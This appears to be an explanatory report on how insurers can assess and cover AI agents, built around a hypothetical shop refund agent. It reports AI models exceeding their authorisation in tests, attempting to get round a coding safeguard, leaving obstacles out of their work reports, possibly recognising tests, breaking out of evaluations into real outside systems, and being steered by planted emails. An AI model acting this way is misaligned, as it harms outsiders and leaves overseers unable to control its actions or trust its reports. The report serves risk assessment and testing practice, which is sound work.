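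Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation. The 29.2% figure is too high if the model attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, and too low if it held back because it suspected a test. AISI says this awareness may explain some of the behaviour, but thinks Astra might still attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

The insurer can get a more relevant estimate from the shop itself. Suppose the refund agent handles 50,000 complaints a year, and in 500 of them the shop owes the customer more than the agent may pay. If the agent exceeds its limit in 8% of those cases, it will make 40 unauthorised refunds a year, and at 0.5% it will make two or three. The shop can count the 500 cases in its order database and measure how often the agent exceeds its limit by running it on copies of them in a sandbox.

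Many of those refunds would cost the shop little, because it owed the money anyway. Expensive violations are more likely to resemble the faulty batch, where one decision by the agent leads to hundreds of payments. A cap on the agent's total daily refunds would limit that loss regardless of why the agent made the decision.

Scope violations could also hit many policyholders at once without any attacker. On AISI's test, the rate of complete attacks was more than four times as high for Astra as for Sol. If a new model were similarly more likely to exceed refund limits than the one it replaced, every insured shop that switched to it would take on the extra risk, perhaps in the same week.

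### Coding work gives the opposite ranking

OpenAI says that, across its alignment tests as a whole, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* summarises OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings of misbehaviour as Sol. Astra never tried to get round a Codex safeguard called Auto-Review, while Sol's rate of attempts was 5%.

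These findings don't necessarily conflict with AISI's, because the tasks were different. A model might respect the limits of everyday coding work and still break the rules of a hacking exercise when it runs out of permitted options. But an underwriter would prefer Sol based on AISI's test and Astra based on OpenAI's. The Codex tasks are probably closer to the work of a business that wants to insure a coding agent. Their weakness is that OpenAI was testing its own product on jobs from its own company, where permissions and staff habits may be unusual.

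OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem on 9 September, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI published its 29.2% figure nineteen days later. The refund agent's work differs from both coding and hacking, so the shop can't use either ranking to decide which model to choose.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

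In late September, OpenAI scrapped its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, partly because of the model's scope violations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what work it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

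A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable models after a pause, with their internet access cut off. But the release is not good evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem of agents exceeding their scope. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work. AISI's 29.2% came from a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra.

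The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. This may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way elsewhere. But an insurer should give less weight to good behaviour in a test that the model probably recognised.

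Reporting got worse in one respect, with GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had detected when describing its work. In the shop, the refund agent might write that it had settled a complaint without mentioning that the order lookup had failed and it had guessed the purchase date. The record of tool calls would show the failed lookup, but a manager who read only the summary would see nothing wrong, and the shop might not discover the loss until after its policy had expired.

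### When the test itself causes the loss

In July 2026, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal security evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations. Anthropic now counts four such incidents. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the real internet by mistake.

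Other testers have found similar cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports one found by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Help Net Security also describes an OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian health system's statistics portal and opened files that were not public.

The organisations affected had not agreed to take part in a test. An insurer that requires red teaming before it offers cover could therefore create a new source of claims. A test of the refund agent is far less dangerous than a hacking exercise, but it could still hurt outsiders. For example, if the tester forgot to replace the shop's real mailbox, the agent might send one customer's order history to another.

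It may be hard to decide who should pay. Anthropic ran models without their usual cyber safeguards, an outside partner had built all four evaluations, and the models did things that neither company wanted. An injured organisation could plausibly seek compensation from either company or both. In the shop's case, it might also seek compensation from the shop, and perhaps argue that the insurer shared the blame for demanding the test.

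The shop and the testing firm can agree by contract how to divide the cost, but an injured stranger can still sue either of them. The shop also can't consent on behalf of its payment company or email provider, so the tester needs their permission before touching their systems. The testing firm's errors-and-omissions policy may not help if it contains an AI exclusion as broad as Berkley's. The insurer should therefore ask to see that policy before requiring a test, and check that it covers harm to outsiders caused by an agent under test.

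Testers can incur costs even if nobody is harmed. AISI stopped all the runs, isolated the machines, and spent days reviewing what the agents had done. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. A policy that pays only for damage to third parties would not cover costs like these.

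An insurer can reduce the risk by asking about the test environment before testing begins. Most of the questions below come from what went wrong in 2026.

| Question for the tester | Reason to ask |
|---|---|
| Which real systems can the agent reach, and who has checked? | Claude had internet access that nobody intended |
| Who watches the runs, and can they stop one immediately? | AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity only after it had happened |
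| Can the agent finish the task without breaking a rule? | Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that it couldn't |
| Can one run leave anything behind for the next? | AISI's agents reused accounts that other agents had created |
| Has everyone whose systems the test will touch agreed to it? | GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had broken its terms of service |
| When did the tester last review these precautions? | AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with older, weaker models |
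| Whose policy pays if an outsider suffers a loss? | An AI exclusion may remove the testing firm's cover |

Good answers make an accident less likely but don't rule one out. AISI published an update on its security changes on 1 October and said that work remained. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in a later test on a simulated company network, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended. This time AISI had disabled internet access, so the error made the result harder to interpret but didn't expose anyone outside.

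## What must the record of a test contain for an insurer to rely on it?

An underwriter is rarely present when a tester attacks an agent, so she has to judge the test by its record. A claims adjuster may read the same record a year later to find out what the insured business knew about its agent's weaknesses. Both need to be able to tell from the record which system the tester examined, what happened, and whether the results still apply.

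AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists in detail what to record. AIUC sent it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, which had asked for comments on draft advice to banks and other financial firms that use AI. AIUC, which profits from assessments of this kind, was describing how a firm should judge its own agents, but an insurer judging an applicant's agent needs much the same information. Its worked example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund.

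### Which system the tester examined

The record should begin with the system boundary, which is a list of every part of the refund agent that the test covered, from the model to the staff who handle larger refunds. AIUC also considers it insufficient to assess the model alone.

Each part needs a version number or a date, because "the latest Claude model" will mean something different in three months. The tester should attach the agent's exact instructions, since a small edit can change the results, as AISI found with GPT-6 Astra. The record should also state whether the model's provider has to tell the shop about changes. If it doesn't, the shop may not know which version it is running.

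A shop can easily be wrong about its agent's permissions. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), by ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents, reports that agents can frequently do more than their product teams intended, often because tools that are safe separately become dangerous together. The tester should therefore copy the permissions from the payment system and the mailbox instead of relying on the shop's description. She might find that the login the agent uses for refunds can also issue gift cards.

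The record must also state the operating envelope, which AIUC defines as the authorised tasks, users, data, tools, actions, limits and approval rules within which an organisation has approved a system to operate. The refund agent's envelope covers only retail customers, under the shop's existing refund rules. If the shop starts using the agent for wholesale customers, whose orders run to thousands of dollars, the agent is working outside its envelope even though none of its components have changed. The old test is then poor evidence of how it will behave.

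### What to settle before the first attack

Before testing, the tester should write down who the imagined attacker is, where the attacks will come from, how many attempts to make and how to grade them. ZwillGen also decides beforehand which test accounts to use, which actions to prohibit and when to stop.

She should also date the acceptance criteria, which are the results the agent must achieve to pass, because a shop that chooses them after the test can always choose ones its agent meets. Suppose the agent pays an attacker in 3 of 100 attempts. The agent fails if the shop had already required zero payments, but a shop that waited could announce that anything under 5% is acceptable. Different outcomes also need different criteria. The shop might tolerate no payments to the wrong card, but accept that the agent will wrongly refuse 2% of genuine claims.

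A shop can also mislead an insurer without altering any figures, by hiring three testers and sending in only the best report. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of three independent tests has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one. The record should therefore list every test of the agent in the past year, including any that the shop abandoned. If the application asks the shop to confirm that the list is complete, leaving out a bad result makes that answer false.

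### Evidence of what the agent did

For each finding, the tester should keep enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it. ZwillGen saves prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs, configuration changes, screenshots and any changes in the agent's strategy. In its example, a gym member in Australia asked an AI agent to book a class, and the agent found a way to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. When a class was full, the agent tried a cancellation function on another member's place, which moved its user up the waiting list. A record showing only the user's new place on the list would make this look like a success.

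The FSB's draft suggested in several places that firms should log an agent's reasoning. AIUC objects that displayed reasoning may not match the steps the model took, as an annex to the draft acknowledges. AIUC prefers execution records, which include what the agent read, each tool call and its result, the permissions used, the outcome of automatic checks, any human approvals and the consequences. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning includes the words "the manager has approved this", but the approvals log is empty. An adjuster who relied on the reasoning would blame the manager for a payment she had not approved.

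AIUC would still allow summaries of the reasoning as unverified explanations. Trout and colleagues would ideally go further and reconstruct an agent's full chain of thought after an incident. These positions are compatible if investigators use the reasoning to decide where to look and the execution records to establish what happened. But stored reasoning can expose private or legally protected information, so a company that keeps only the reasoning or the tool calls should keep the tool calls.

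### Severity, repairs and retests

Testers usually rate each finding as low, medium or high, but an underwriter needs to know the possible loss in dollars. AIUC suggests recording the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long the business would take to detect and reverse a mistake. If the refund agent can pay one $180 refund a minute and nobody checks the account for twelve hours, the shop could lose $129,600. A daily refund limit of $10,000 would cap the loss at $20,000, because the twelve hours could fall across two days.

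ZwillGen also classifies findings by cause, because different causes need different repairs. The shop can fix a missing date check by changing its payment software. It can do little about a model that obeys planted text except choose another model or limit what the agent can do. If staff approve false claims, the cause may be the approval screen. ZwillGen finds that an agent may describe a request too narrowly or divide a serious action into steps that each look ordinary, so staff should see the original order as well as the agent's summary.

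The tester should keep the original failure in the record even after the business has repaired it. The retest should include the attack that worked, new versions of it, and genuine requests, since a repair might block only the original wording or make the agent refuse honest customers. Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between, and higher premiums or non-renewal for businesses that don't make the repairs. Each unresolved finding needs a named owner, a deadline and a temporary safeguard.

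### A specimen record

The sample record below uses the four planted emails described earlier, each sent a hundred times. It also includes fifty cases without an attacker, in which a customer asks for more than $200 and the agent should pass the request to staff. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| System | Model version and date; instructions of 4 January (attached); payment software 5.1; staff queue included |
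| Operating envelope | Retail refunds up to $200, on orders under 30 days old, to the original card |
| Permissions | Reads email and orders; pays refunds; cannot change a customer's card |
| Attacker | A stranger who can send email and buy goods |
| Attacks | 4 planted requests written for this agent, 100 attempts each |
| Criteria, dated 8 January | No payment outside the envelope; no more than 2% of genuine claims refused |
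| Grading | Comparison of payment accounts before and after; one person read every tool log |
| Results, 11–15 January | 30 payments on old orders; staff approved 3 false claims; the agent split refunds in 5 of 50 cases; it refused 1 of 100 genuine claims; no discarded runs |
| Severity | Old orders: up to $129,600 in 12 hours. Split refunds: no limit on the total |
| Repair | Date check added to the payment software on 20 January |
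| Retest, 22 January | No payments in 100 old attacks or 100 new ones; 2 of 100 genuine claims refused |
| Open findings | Split refunds: the head of payments must fix by 31 March, with second refunds on an order capped at $2,000 a day in total until then. False claims: new approval screen due by 28 February |
| Tester | Outside firm, chosen and paid by the shop; saw the instructions and logs but not the payment code |
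| Other tests in the past year | None |
| Expiry | 15 July, or any material change before then |

The shop could truthfully summarise the January retest as "passed", but that would leave out the split refunds, the claims that staff approved and the expiry date. The same word could describe a test that made only ten attempts, against the model alone, with the pass threshold chosen afterwards. With the full record, the underwriter would know about the split refunds and could offer cover on condition that the shop fixes them by 31 March.

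### Changes that make the record out of date

AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion about the system. Its list includes changes to the model, safety settings, instructions, data, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring, human oversight, suppliers, customers and scale of use. The list also includes new threats and near misses, so a record can go out of date even if the shop has changed nothing.

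AIUC usually prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the business can show which parts the change did not affect.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All attacks, scope cases and genuine requests |
| Refund limit rises to $500 | Scope cases near the new limit; the severity estimates |
| Agent starts reading parcel-tracking pages | Planted text on those pages |
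| An outside call centre takes over approvals | False claims in the approval queue |
| Shop opens in a second country | Attacks and genuine requests in the new language; local refund rules |
| Researchers publish a new type of attack | That attack, against the current system |

The effects of switching to a new model are harder to limit than those of any other change, because the model influences nearly everything the agent does. The shop could probably still rely on its earlier check that the payment software blocks refunds above $200, since that software works the same way whichever model sends the request.

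An insurer's policy should list the changes that must be reported, such as a new model or a higher refund limit, and set a deadline for reporting them. This would cause fewer disputes than simply copying in the definition of material change. With only that definition, a shop that edits its agent's instructions every week could not tell which edits it had to report, and might find out only after a loss.

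### The tester's independence and access

AIUC recommends that reviewers have no role in developing the agent or running it day to day. They can be employees if the business has people who are skilled and independent enough. An outside firm may also lack independence, because it may want to be hired again. The record should therefore state who chose and paid the tester, who could change the draft, and whether the tester sells a product that fixes the problems it finds.

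Relying too heavily on one testing firm is risky for an insurer, even if the firm is good. AIUC warns that a small number of assessors or methods could create "correlated false confidence". If one firm tests five hundred insured shops and never tries text hidden in attachments, all five hundred may share a weakness that the insurer doesn't know about.

The tester's access affects how much a clean result proves. A tester who sees only the chat window and a public email address can imitate a stranger. One who can also read the instructions, logs and payment rules will find more weaknesses in the same time. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that wider access costs money and creates security risks, but advise insurers to reward it with meaningfully lower premiums. The tester must also be able to protect any information the shop shares with her.

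### Checking an old test or running a new one

An insurer that doubts a record can have someone check the original test or run new attacks on the agent. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls checking the original test a confirmatory assessment and describes three forms of it.

In replication, a reviewer repeats some of the tests, usually those with surprising, safety-critical or borderline results. Suppose the refund agent made no improper payments in 200 attempts. A reviewer who reran twenty might discover that the payment tool's login had expired, so the agent couldn't have paid anyone. Replication can also expose biased grading, or results that depend on small changes in wording. The reviewer needs nearly the same version of the system and careful notes on the original method. Even then, the results will vary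 somewhat because models don't always respond the same way.

A methodology review checks whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. A reviewer might notice that all the attacks on the refund agent tried to get money and none tried to get customers' data, but she would not discover the expired login from the test plan. A holistic review examines the reasoning from the results to the conclusion, and can catch someone treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But it relies on documents, which may describe how the shop intended its controls to work rather than how they actually work.

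A new adversarial test can find weaknesses that the earlier test didn't look for, but it won't necessarily explain why the earlier test went wrong. An underwriter who can pay for only a few days' work should first replicate the results that matter most to her decision, which may take hours, and spend the remaining time on new attacks against the refund tool. The Forum's report concerns dangers such as biological weapons and reflects the practices of the developers under assessment, but its distinction between checking a test and extending it applies equally to a shop.

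### From the application to the claim

A representation is a statement of fact that an applicant makes to an insurer. If it is false and material, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* explains that under US law the misstatement generally need not be deliberate. A misstatement is material if it matters to the risk insured, and a central question is whether the underwriter would have accepted the risk had she known the truth. The misstatement doesn't have to concern the loss being claimed. If the shop gave a false answer about refund limits, it could therefore lose its cover for an unrelated data leak.

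In a well-known cyber insurance case, International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, suffered a ransomware attack in May 2022, a month after its policy from Travelers began. Travelers denied the claim and in July asked a federal court to declare the $1 million policy void, according to Reed Smith (2022). ICS had answered "yes" when asked whether it required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, for "administrative or privileged access". Travelers alleged that ICS used it only to protect its firewall, and not the server that the attackers reached. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known.

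Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, written by lawyers while the case was open, suggested that Travelers might have difficulty persuading the court. Travelers never had to, because on 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to rescind the policy from its start and agreed that the policy would pay no past, present or future claims. They ended the case permanently and each paid its own costs, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

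ICS agreed to this outcome, so the case is a warning to applicants but not a ruling on how courts should read an ambiguous answer. The refund agent could easily lead to a similar dispute. If the insurer asks on the application whether the agent has a refund limit, a shop that wrote the limit only in the agent's instructions can answer "yes" in good faith. After a loss, the insurer may say it took the answer to mean a limit enforced by software. A detailed test record would protect the shop because it shows exactly what the shop told the insurer.

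A representation describes the facts when the shop applies, so an insurer that wants a control to stay in place needs a continuing condition in the policy. If the shop truthfully reports its date check in January and switches it off during a sale in April, its application was still accurate. The insurer's right to refuse a claim would then depend on whether the policy required the shop to keep the check on, and on what the policy and the law provide for a breach of that requirement.

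Suppose the shop misses its March deadline for fixing split refunds. In May, customers discover that they can get the agent to pay claims that staff would have refused by splitting them into parts. The shop loses $2,000 a day for thirty days before anyone notices, a total of $60,000. If the insurer had the full record and sold the policy without requiring the repair, it would struggle to argue that the shop had concealed the weakness. If the repair was a condition of cover, the shop may not be paid. If the shop had sent only the word "passed", the insurer could claim that the shop had hidden a material fact and try to rescind the whole policy.

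Trout and colleagues expect investigators to ask whether a business ignored warnings from its own tests. If split refunds had also harmed someone outside the shop, that person's lawyer might ask the same question as the insurer, and could use the open finding as evidence that the shop knew about the problem and did nothing.

### When nobody broke in

Even if the application was accurate, the insurer pays only if the loss meets the policy's trigger, the type of event that activates the cover. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that cyber cover often depends on defined terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access". An agent may cause a loss while using a login that its owner gave it. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. No hacker would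 be involved, and the agent's initial access would be authorised.

Some such losses would still qualify. QBE told Reuters, for *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, that its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that result from AI. If a planted email made the refund agent send out customers' order histories, the shop could point to an outside attacker and a data breach. The $60,000 in split refunds would be much harder to claim under a cyber policy, because the agent used its own payment login, the customers asked openly, and no system failed. Morgan Lewis suggests that a costly decision by an agent working as designed may look more like an operational or professional loss, which another policy might or might not cover.

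The shop could argue that the agent's access was unauthorised because the agent exceeded its authority. The insurer could reply that the login was valid and the payment software allowed each payment. The operating envelope and the logs can show that the shop never permitted split refunds, but the policy's definitions determine whether that makes the access unauthorised. *When AI goes off-script*, by insurance lawyers at Browne Jacobson, says it is "far from clear" whether existing policy wordings cover an agent's autonomous acts. Morgan Lewis advises businesses to log an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, as well as human approvals.

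The best time to settle the question is before buying the policy. Fenwick, another law firm, advises policyholders to read the application together with the policy's definitions, exclusions and endorsements, because wording that never mentions AI can still exclude AI losses. The shop could ask the insurer in writing whether it would pay for split refunds. If it would, the shop should also check how much. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

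### Was it the model's fault?

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers limit accumulation risk by excluding, for now, losses caused by failures in the models that businesses buy from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But to apply the exclusion, an adjuster has to distinguish the model's failure from mistakes by the business that built the agent.

Suppose the refund agent tells several hundred customers that the shop accepts returns for a year, and the shop has to honour this. The adjuster would first check whether the agent's instructions contained a typing error or its search tool had retrieved another company's policy. If so, the fault lies with the shop's setup and the exclusion shouldn't apply. If both were correct, she could send the same text to the model without the shop's other software and see whether it invents the same promise. She may have to repeat this many times,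 because a model can give different answers to the same question. Trout and colleagues also suggest checking whether the instructions put the model under inappropriate pressure, and whether any data used to train it further was accurate.

All of this requires the shop to have kept the instructions, the retrieved text, and the model's version and answers. Logs of the shop's own systems may not be enough, because an agent can act on a web page that later changes or disappears, so the shop should save a copy of what the agent read. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation, but argue that the evidence should exist for those that are.

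Missing logs may hurt the insurer more than the shop, since in the United States an insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. Even complete logs might not settle every case. If the model invents the refund policy and the payment software fails to check the date, both contributed to the loss, and the insurance policy should state whether the exclusion removes all, part or none of the cover.

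### How much to tell the insurer

A full record helps the underwriter but could also help someone who sues the shop. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, so some companies have lawyers direct their testing. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain that US courts mostly look at a communication's main purpose to decide whether it is privileged. They knew of no ruling on AI red teaming but thought privilege would probably cover tests a lawyer directed in order to advise on legal compliance. A test that the shop commissions to get insurance has a business purpose, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

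Courts have been sceptical of similar claims of legal privilege over reports written after data breaches. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* describes a 2025 Australian ruling that the health insurer Medibank had to hand over three reports by the consultancy Deloitte because legal advice was not their dominant purpose. In 2020 a US court refused to protect a report for the bank Capital One from disclosure, noting that the IT department had paid for it and the bank had shared it widely.

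Disclosure can also destroy existing privilege. Eichen and colleagues warn that giving an outsider even a summary may expose the underlying findings and related documents. They consider it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible, but an underwriter wants fuller disclosure.

Insurers already have trouble getting written records of cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, found that lawyers often refuse to give insurers anything in writing about a breach and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. It also found that some lawyers tried, before any loss, to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities (quoted in FAIR Institute, *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines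 Cybersecurity*). If lawyers treat tests of AI agents the same way, an insurer that demands full records may get tests designed to find very little.

Eichen and colleagues suggest separating business tests from legal ones and giving each its own team. The shop could then send its insurer the business test and keep its lawyers' analysis private. But if the insurance application asks about known weaknesses, the shop must still disclose any that only the legal team found, because privilege protects the lawyers' report and not the underlying facts. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a broader solution for cyberattacks. The law would keep investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but would require companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened.

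Security is another reason to limit what the shop sends, since the full text of a successful attack would help a thief. AIUC recommends giving each reader only the detail that reader needs. The underwriter needs to know that text hidden in a receipt produced thirty improper payments, but doesn't need the text itself. The tester can keep that in secure storage and put a digital fingerprint of the file in the record, so that an adjuster can later check that nobody has altered it. Open findings are sensitive even without the attack text, so an insurer that collects them from five hundred shops has to guard them well. A thief who stole the collection would know which shops to attack and where each was weak.

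## How do certifiers and insurers use these tests today?

The best-documented route from an adversarial test to an insurance policy is AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. AIUC attacks the applicant's agent, an outside auditor inspects the controls around it, and a company that passes gets a certificate that can help it buy insurance. The standard has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Limebear counts 130 controls for meeting them, half mandatory and half optional, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide written for the certified company ElevenLabs. The requirements that apply depend on what an agent can do, so a voice agent faces tests that a text-only agent doesn't.

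### From application to certificate

If the shop wants a certificate for its refund agent, it first has to decide which agents and tools the assessment will cover. Schellman, an auditing firm, says that companies with several agents typically start with those that have the most autonomy, have access to the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. The refund agent would therefore come well before one that drafts product descriptions.

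In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the applicant decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB in July 2026, but the list of requirements and controls it sent with the proposal doesn't contain it. The shop might be able to leave out the tool that opens attachments and still call its agent certified. An underwriter therefore has to compare the certificate's scope with the agent she is asked to insure.

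AIUC's staff then look for missing policies, documents and safeguards. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, AIUC also helps the company close those gaps before testing starts. AIUC then attacks the agent, trying to plant instructions, extract data, trigger unsafe tool calls and get the agent to make up answers. Limebear says AIUC runs these attacks on the company's production system. A successful attack on the refund agent could pay out real money, so the shop should insist on test accounts.

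The auditor's work is separate from the attacks, which neither Sensiba nor the British certification company BSI runs. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that AIUC-1 auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI describes its part, in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

AIUC told the FSB that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue it, but AIUC is the better authority on its own procedure.

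| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose which agent to certify | The shop |
| Find and close gaps | The shop, with AIUC's help |
| Attack the agent, before certification and every quarter | AIUC |
| Inspect policies, code, settings and logs | An auditor that the shop chooses and AIUC accredits |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay the claims | Insurers that AIUC has not named |

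Schellman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts twelve months, during which AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and renewal requires a new audit of all the controls. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and underwriters have the same reason to ask. The published requirements don't state whether an agent that fails a quarterly test keeps its certificate, so an insurance policy that depends on certification should state how a failed test affects the cover.

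If the shop switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, AIUC might not attack the new version for three months. To cover that gap, the standard requires a named person to approve important changes, such as a new model or a change that moves evaluation results by 10% in either direction. The company also has to test the changed system itself before releasing it. An insurer that wants an outsider to repeat the attacks after a model change has to write that into the policy.

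### What the standard requires of the refund agent

AIUC can revise the standard every quarter, so an underwriter should check which release the auditor used. Under B001, the adversarial testing requirement in the July 2026 release, a company must have a programme to test whether its agent withstands hostile inputs and prompt injection. The company should list attack types, for example from a classification by the US standards agency NIST, and test against them at least quarterly. It should also store the test cases and results securely, and give each repair an owner and a deadline that reflect the severity of the flaw. AIUC's examples of suitable tests include red teaming, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls.

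B001 sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of attempts. It also doesn't mention adaptive attacks, although CAISI's red team showed how much worse an agent can do against them than against a fixed library of attacks. AIUC's testers may well do more than B001 requires, but the requirement alone doesn't guarantee that two certified agents faced equally difficult attacks or did equally well against them.

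D003 covers the controls on an agent's tools. The company should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call before carrying it out, limit the number and value of transactions, and log every call. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. The shop's payment software already has some of these controls. D003 would also close the software's gap on old orders if the shop included the order date in its checks.

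Split refunds are harder to catch, because only a cap on the total refunded per order would stop them. D003 requires "rate limits and transaction caps" without specifying which ones, so a shop could plausibly meet the requirement and still be vulnerable to split refunds.

D004 requires outside assessors to test those controls at least every three months. They must evaluate whether the agent's tool calls can carry out unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond their intended scope. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the requirement on the compliance website myctrl.tools, lists it as mandatory for agents that automate tasks. The assessors must report the types of risk tested, their methods, their findings and the progress of repairs.

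The tests chosen under D004 depend on the company's own list of risks. If the shop hasn't thought of split refunds, the assessors may not try them. A shop that knows about this risk can use another requirement, C012, which provides for quarterly outside tests of customer-specific risks. The standard therefore works best for companies that already understand how their agent could lose them money. An underwriter can help the others by sending them a list of losses she has seen elsewhere.

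For some dangers, the certificate relies on evidence from another company. The main control against using an agent for cyberattacks is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. This hardly matters for the refund agent, which can't write or run code. But an insurer covering a certified coding agent could be relying on the developer's tests of its own model without realising it.

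### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which sells software for building voice agents, announced in February 2026 what it called a first-of-its-kind insurance policy, made possible by an AIUC-1 certificate. It reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". AIUC published a similar announcement, *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), on 11 February.

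Neither announcement gives a failure rate, overall or by category, or describes how serious any failures were, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents resisted every attack or failed some and passed anyway. Both also leave out the insurer's name, the policy limits, the exclusions and the price. AIUC refers only to "leading insurers". Much of the missing information probably exists, since Limebear says that the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category and that companies get a full audit report. An underwriter who saw ElevenLabs' report had far more information than the public does.

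It is also unclear from the announcements whom the policy protects. AIUC says insurers can now underwrite the actions of agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers, of which there are more than three million. A customer might be able to claim on the policy directly, or it might have to seek compensation from ElevenLabs, which would then make its own claim. The difference could determine whether the customer still needs to buy its own cover.

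The three million agents can't all have been examined in fewer than 6,000 tests, and ElevenLabs doesn't claim they were. It says an agent built on its platform starts "up to 75% of the way" towards its own certification. Limebear gives the example of Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website that certified its enquiries agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests.

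The remaining quarter may matter most to an insurer, because it includes the customer's own instructions and tools. AIUC similarly warned the FSB that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured and controlled its system properly. If the shop built its refund agent on a certified platform but forgot the date check, the agent would still pay refunds on old orders.

Neither company names the auditor. Schellman announced on 3 February that it was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. The ElevenLabs policy followed eight days later, although certification usually takes at least four weeks. The audit may, for example, have begun before Schellman's announcement. An underwriter would still want to know who did the audit and whether AIUC had accredited them by then.

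Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said that ElevenLabs was the first company "to prove this model works at scale". ElevenLabs showed that a certificate can persuade an insurer to sell a policy, but the policy had only just begun, so it was too early to tell whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

### Armilla, Munich Re and the general insurers

ElevenLabs said businesses could now insure their agents "just like any other employee". Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla told Newsmax (*Who Covers AI Business Blunders?*, 2026) that a commercial property firm had tried to do this but had to buy a special policy.

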